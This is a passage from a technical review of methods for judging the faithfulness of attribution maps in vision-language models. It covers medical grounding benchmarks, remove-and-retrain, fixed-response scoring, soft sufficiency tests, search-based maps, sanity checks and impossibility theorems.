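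MedFocus's IoU of 37.9 is well above the limit for a whole-image box, but its 11 candidate regions come from ImaGenome, which also supplies the largest share of the benchmark. The candidates are therefore likely to resemble ImaGenome's reference boxes in size and position. MedFocus leads the next best method by 15.0 points on ImaGenome, 10.3 on PadChest-GR and only 1.2 on VinDR-CXR. The lead on PadChest-GR suggests that this resemblance does not fully explain MedFocus's results. On VinDR-CXR, where many abnormalities are much smaller than a lung, occlusion is more precise than MedFocus, at 22% against 16%.

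MedFocus also chooses the lungs very often. For direct answers on ImaGenome, it selects the left lung in 75% of cases and the right lung in 74%. Xiong and colleagues do not compare MedFocus with a box that always covers both lungs. That comparison would show how much of the score comes from testing the model and how much from knowing where abnormalities usually appear.

The MedFocus experiments tested whether blacking out any area would have the same effect. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the selected region blacked out and 0.57 with a box of the same size blacked out on the opposite side of the image. Some difference is inevitable, because MedFocus selects the region that lowers the probability most. The check still rules out that the model reacts equally to any black box of that size.

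The method does not appear to benefit from sharing an editing tool with the benchmark. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the black boxes with RadEdit's healthy tissue, the method's IoU fell from 37.9 to 32.3.

### How much the tested regions settle

The three checks make MedGround-Bench a better test of faithfulness than an outline alone, but only 5.3% of trials pass them. The three collections provide 6,170 questions, which six models each answer in two ways, for a total of 74,040 trials. The two MedGemma models account for 53% of the trials that pass. As in the patching studies that filter their samples, the results cover only cases where the model depends on the marked region, so they cannot be used to measure how often a method would wrongly highlight the abnormality when the model had relied on something else.

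Editing the inside of the boxes tests whether the abnormality is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient on its own. The edits outside the boxes come closer to testing sufficiency, but they leave a recognisable chest around the abnormality, and the model may need that context. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also use evidence elsewhere in the image. To recognise an enlarged heart, for example, it may compare the heart's width with the chest's. A map that highlights both could correctly show what the model used and still lose precision.

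The model may also use only part of a box. Suppose the box covers 40 cells, but the answer depends on 8 of them. A map that highlights exactly those 8 cells has a precision of 100% and an IoU of 20%, while a map that fills the box scores 100% on both. Precision is therefore a useful second measure, although it can be high for a map that finds only a small part of the evidence. Editing smaller parts of each box separately would narrow the reference region.

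The benchmark also omits most activation-based methods. Xiong and colleagues tested two methods based on attention weights but no logit-lens methods, so TAM and ERCR have no scores on these regions. Yes-or-no questions would be difficult for both, because the raw logit-lens map for "yes" is the same for every question when the image comes before the question. A fair test would also need maps for the name of the abnormality.

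## Can a map be judged when the right answer is unknown?

Researchers need a reference to score an attribution map against, but they rarely know which evidence the model used. MedGround-Bench could establish a tested region in only about one trial in twenty. For other answers, researchers rely on indirect tests, and a map can score well on each of these for reasons other than faithfulness.

### Retraining on altered images

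A deletion test assumes that the answer's probability falls because evidence was removed. But a photograph with a grey square is unlike the model's training data, so the square itself may affect its output. Suppose the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a square covers the hydrant, and from 0.9 to 0.6 when it covers empty sky. Half of the drop for the hydrant may be due to the square itself rather than the loss of the hydrant.

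Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy for image classifiers called ROAR, short for Remove And Retrain:

1. Compute a map for every image in the dataset with one attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels of each image, for example the top 30%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.

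The new classifier was trained on images with such gaps, so the gaps themselves should no longer lower its accuracy. If its accuracy is still low, the method probably found informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues report that accuracy fell far less with retraining than without it. They take this to suggest that retraining controls for the artefacts, but the new classifier may also have learned to use evidence that the original one did not use.

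The main objection to ROAR is that it measures a series of retrained models, so, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, it indicates which features matter in the dataset. Suppose the original classifier relies on a hydrant and a map correctly marks it. A classifier retrained on photographs without hydrants could learn to rely on the road and kerb and stay accurate, and the correct map would get a poor score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the accuracy a new classifier can reach depends on how much information about the class the altered images contain. A hydrant-shaped gap still contains a good deal of that information.

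ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for each method and each share of removed pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five shares with three trainings each, 120 in total, so it used the small images of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. The same comparison on a vision-language model would mean training billions of parameters 120 times, and the results would describe the retrained models instead of the original.

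Keeping the model unchanged and altering less of the image takes less compute. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* tests maps by removing or restoring only 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels, partly to limit the effect of unnatural images. This works for deletion, because removing 10% of the pixels leaves 90% of the photograph intact. But in an insertion test, restoring only 10% leaves 90% of the image blank or blurred, so the smallest insertion tests use the least natural images.

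### Keeping the response fixed

Li and colleagues reject perturbation tests because altering the image can change the text the model writes. They also consider the tests too computationally demanding, because the number of runs grows with the number of words times the number of regions.

Fixed-response scoring answers the objection about changed text. The researcher gives the model the altered image together with the original response up to the target word, then reads the probability of that word:

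s(image) = log p(word | earlier words of the original response, image)

If altering the image lowers the probability of "hydrant" from 0.8 to 0.2, s falls by ln 4, or 1.39. Testing one word's map by deletion and insertion at three sizes takes only six runs on partly altered images, plus one run each on the original and the fully altered image. All words can share those last two runs.

The evaluation of ERCR used this method on four models. In InternVL3-2B, removing the top 10% of pixels typically lowered the probability of the object word by a factor of 1.2 with raw logit-lens maps, 2.6 with TAM and 3.5 with ERCR. The insertion test separated the methods less well. In Qwen2-VL-2B, restoring the top 10% of pixels raised the probability by factors of 6.0, 7.4 and 9.1, in the same order, but restoring the top 30% raised it by factors of 15.4, 16.3 and 16.9. All three methods read the same hidden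 states, so these results cannot show whether activation-based or gradient-based methods are better.

Fixed-response scoring does not show what the model would have written. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer stays the same, but a fall to 0.4 might change it to "No". *AnswerMap* measures this directly by letting the model answer again and counting changed answers.

The fixed words can also make the answer predictable without the image. Suppose a model writes "fire hydrant", and hiding the hydrant lowers the probability of "fire" from 0.40 to 0.05 but that of "hydrant" after "fire" only from 0.98 to 0.95. Scoring "hydrant" alone gives a drop of 0.03 in natural log-probability, while scoring both words gives 2.11. The problem is greater when a model reasons before it answers. Yuan and colleagues keep the generated reasoning fixed because it is part of what they want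 to explain. But if the reasoning already mentions a hydrant beside the kerb, the model can predict "Yes" from the text even when the photograph is fully blurred. Scoring only the final answer would then miss image evidence that influenced the answer through the reasoning.

A deletion curve may also be flat simply because the model hardly uses the image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of several multimodal models fell only marginally when up to 75% of the visual evidence was hidden, and concludes that the models often relied on the wording and format of the question. No map can do well in a deletion test on such a question. Researchers can identify these cases by first measuring how much the answer's probability falls when the whole image is blurred. If it hardly falls, the deletion test is almost useless for comparing maps.

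### Dense and sparse maps

Ordinary deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the regions. Soft tests also use the size of the scores, by treating each score as the probability of keeping that part of the input. A token with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the random trials, and in the others its vector is set to zero. Let D₀ be the distance between the model's output probabilities for the original input and for an input of zeros. D_keep is the distance when the test keeps tokens with these probabilities, and D_remove is the distance when it removes them with the same probabilities. The two scores are

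Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness, which is close to necessity. Higher is better for both. If D₀ is 0.5, D_keep is 0.2 and D_remove is 0.4, Soft-NS is 0.6 and Soft-NC is 0.8.

Huang and Chan noticed that maps with higher scores keep more of the input, which can raise their Soft-NS without making them more accurate. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores ranked second out of eight methods, with a Soft-NS of 0.132 compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients.

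To solve this, they compare all methods at the same expected share of kept tokens, π. They raise every score on a map to a power α, chosen so that the resulting scores average π. The table shows two maps of four patches with π set to 0.3.

| Map | Original scores | Patches kept on average | α | New scores | Patches kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.64, 0.36, 0.16, 0.04 | 1.2 |
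| Sparse | 0.64, 0.16, 0, 0 | 0.8 | ½ | 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 | 1.2 |

The order of the patches stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve as π-Soft-NS or π-Soft-NC. Under this measure, random scores came last on the film reviews for both text models they tested. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing each token's representation, came first on one model and second on the other. It had originally come last because it kept only 8 words.

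The ranking still depends on which of the two scores a researcher chooses. Averaged over five text collections, the paper's own gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM, was the best of nine on π-Soft-NC for both models but only seventh on π-Soft-NS. On one model, the π-Soft-NC lead comes from a single collection of yes-or-no questions, where scores exceed 2. Without that collection, raw attention, Value Zeroing and a gradient-based method called DeepLIFT all have higher averages than Grad-ELLM. Random attributions beat three methods on π-Soft-NC for one model and two for the other, so π-Soft-NC does not reliably separate good maps from bad ones.

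Huang and Chan tested the metrics only on text, and there appears to be no published test on images. Deletion and insertion tests for images already remove or add the same number of regions at each step for every method. Controlling for how much each method highlights would be more useful in comparisons with marked regions, where one method may highlight four times as much of the image as another.

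Soft tests on images would face two further difficulties. Many image methods, including TAM and Grad-CAM, set negative scores to zero, and raising zero to a positive power still gives zero. The sparse map in the table therefore cannot keep more than two of its four patches, so it cannot reach a π of 0.6. Image tokens also repeat the same evidence, so keeping equal numbers of tokens does not mean keeping equal amounts of information. For example, if either of two tokens is enough for the answer, keeping each with a probability of 0.5 preserves the answer in 75% of trials.

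### Scores that a search can maximise

A perturbation score can also favour methods that optimise it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that, for every such metric, a search procedure can find the explanation with the best score. The paper's search matched or outperformed established methods such as LIME, and the paper recommends using it to produce explanations.

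Searching directly for regions that score well is reasonable when the score measures exactly what the user wants, such as a small set of regions that is enough for the answer "Yes". But when researchers use the same score to compare the faithfulness of different methods, a search such as EAGLE has a built-in advantage because it optimizes that score.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar search called TRACE, which is unrelated to VTRACE. TRACE draws random sets of regions, shows the model only the regions in one set at a time, and keeps the sets that give the answer the highest probability. It then draws new sets, favouring regions common to the best ones. A greedy search ranks the remaining regions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. IGOS++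 uses gradients to optimise a mask.

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.765 | 0.774 |
| IGOS++ | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| Greedy search | 0.931 | 0.371 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.935 | 0.367 |

A random order of the regions would give equal insertion and deletion areas on average, because both tests would show the model random sets of every size. By this standard, LLaVA-CAM ranked the regions no better than chance. The two searches did far better, but they share EAGLE's advantage.

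Optimising a map for one metric can worsen its score on another. In its main experiments, TRACE maximises only the probability of the answer when the selected regions appear alone, which is what insertion measures. On two image classifiers, starting the greedy search with TRACE improved the insertion area in all six comparisons but worsened the deletion area in all six. For example, on images that a CLIP model classified correctly, the insertion area improved from 0.668 to 0.685 and the deletion area worsened from 0.046 to 0.072.

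Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct answers in which a model reported objects that weren't in the image. Showing Qwen2.5-VL-3B only the regions that TRACE selected corrected 255 of 270 answers, compared with 188 for LLaVA-CAM. This may be useful for repairing answers, but it is weak evidence about what caused the errors, because TRACE searches for regions that produce the right answer and the test counts how often they do.

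Maps made by patching gain the same advantage if researchers judge them by patching. CAAP scores an image patch by restoring its states in a blank run, so a test that does the same favours it. Comparing attribution patching with real patching avoids this problem, because attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result of real patching. A good match shows that the estimate is accurate, but not that patching itself identifies the right evidence.

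### Judging by a different change

Replacing objects with realistic background would test all these methods more fairly, as long as none of them used such edits to make or tune its maps.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, although it uses it to test models' verbal explanations. An image editor removes an object, and the researchers compare the model's answer probabilities before and after:

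shift = ½ · Σ |p_original(answer) − p_edited(answer)|, summed over the possible answers

If "Yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "No" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the shift is 0.3. The same measurement could show whether the regions a map scores higher cause larger shifts. In the following invented example, the model relies mostly on the road and kerb to answer the question about the hydrant.

| Region replaced | Shift | Rank on map A | Rank on map B |
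|---|---|---|---|
| Road and kerb | 0.45 | 2 | 1 |
| Parked car | 0.10 | 3 | 2 |
| Hydrant | 0.05 | 1 | 3 |
| Sky | 0.02 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation with the shifts is 0.4 for map A and 1.0 for map B. The regions should cover the whole image, because a test limited to the highlighted regions would miss evidence that every map overlooked. Some edits should also replace two or more regions together, in case the image contains redundant evidence.

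Realistic edits have their own errors. In an audit of 141 examples from the counterfactual study, both the edit and its description were correct in 124, or 87.9%. Even a successful edit adds new content, so if the editor replaces the road with a meadow, the model may answer "No" because of the meadow rather than because the road is gone. Testing each region with two different replacement backgrounds would help detect this.

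### Random weights and planted evidence

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on the model. An edge detector can produce a convincing outline of a hydrant without using any model. Their weight test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer or all at once, and compares the new map with the original. For example, the gradient of the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights produce a new map. If a method's map barely changes, the method cannot explain what the model learned.

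A companion test trains a model on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a properly trained model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, were insensitive to the model and its training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) states that only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. It also notes that some similarity measures showed a difference between maps that looked almost the same, so the result can depend on the measure.

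*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test also depend on the images and the task. On tasks designed to control for this, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

The test is also easy to pass. A logit-lens map of the final layer would almost certainly change if the weights were random, yet the hidden states used to make it cannot affect the answer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to an image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and suggested that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. For a vision-language model, a researcher would have to keep the response fixed, since a model with random weights writes nonsense. Randomising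 the language model while leaving the image encoder intact would show whether a map reflects more than the encoder's features.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* provides a stronger test because its tasks were designed so that the researchers knew in advance which evidence mattered. They placed a shape and a digit in the same image, then trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. A faithful map should highlight the shape for the first model and the digit for the second. The tested methods did this, and the maps for the trained models looked clearly different from those for a model with random weights.

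Researchers could plant evidence in a photograph without retraining the vision-language model. They could print a random three-digit number on a sign in the photograph and ask the model to read it. Nothing else in the image reveals the number, so a model that consistently answers correctly must be using the digits. Researchers could confirm this for each photograph by changing the number and checking that the answer changes to match.

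Such a test can expose a bad method, but a method that passes may still produce poor maps for harder questions. The digits are small, distinct and easy to locate, while the evidence for "Is this street dangerous?" may be spread across the whole photograph. The planted evidence is also only the minimum that a map should show. The outline of the sign may help the model find the digits, so a map that also highlights the outline is not necessarily wrong.

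### Agreement between maps

When two methods highlight the same region, their agreement supports the result only if they could have made different mistakes. TAM and ERCR both start from the logit lens, so both can highlight an object that the model represents but does not use. Disagreement does not prove that a map is wrong, since gradient maps from a clean and a corrupted run can differ and both be right.

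Comparing maps across models has similar limits. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to a total. Suppose hydrants a and b always appear together, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking puts hydrant a first for one model and hydrant b first for the other, so it is not stable. A stable ranking that puts either hydrant first must be wrong for one of the models. The only other option is to leave the hydrants tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

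The proof assumes that such equally good but different models exist, which is plausible for models trained on photographs full of redundant evidence. A map that stays the same after retraining may therefore describe the dataset better than it describes either the original or the retrained model.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP, which averages over combinations of features. Both methods are complete in the older sense, which concerns the total of the scores. They are also linear, which means that if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

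The main theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one input changes within a small range. It rests on two assumptions:

1. The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range. A black baseline usually meets this condition for a bright pixel.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

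Under these assumptions, take any two ways in which the output might respond inside the range, such as rising or falling. No test based only on the attribution scores can be guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing. Formally, for any such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the test decides correctly, in the worst case, for each of the two kinds of behaviour. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

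For example, suppose two models each take a single pixel as input, with brightness x = 1 and a baseline value of 0. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that, so its output rises to 1.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual brightness, so integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of 1 in both. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

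The plain gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it distinguishes them correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. It can still fail for large changes, such as removing an object.

Integrated gradients can still be useful despite the theorem. In the example, its score correctly predicts what happens when the pixel is changed all the way to the baseline. With several inputs, even that prediction can fail, as with the photographs of two hydrants. The theorem does not apply to attention maps and TAM, because they are not complete and linear, but this does not guarantee that these activation-based methods are any more reliable.

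A worst-case result also doesn't show how often attribution fails on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that even in a very simple class of models, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of them. They then trained ten networks on each of several datasets and checked whether attribution scores could predict the effect of changing one feature. The gradient and two other local methods sometimes beat integrated gradients and SHAP on tabular data, but all the methods were close to random guessing on images.

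The image result is weaker evidence against maps of regions than against maps of individual pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues treated every pixel as a separate feature and tested small changes to ten sampled pixels per image. A single pixel rarely affects the output much, and its effect may be hard to predict even if a map correctly identifies the object that matters. They also tested convolutional classifiers, not vision-language models.

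They advise researchers to define the question precisely and then run the model on inputs that test it. Researchers can find out whether "Yes" depends on the hydrant by editing a few photographs, without an attribution map. A map becomes useful when there are many regions and nobody knows which to edit. Researchers can then judge it by how many fewer edits they need than if they chose regions at random.
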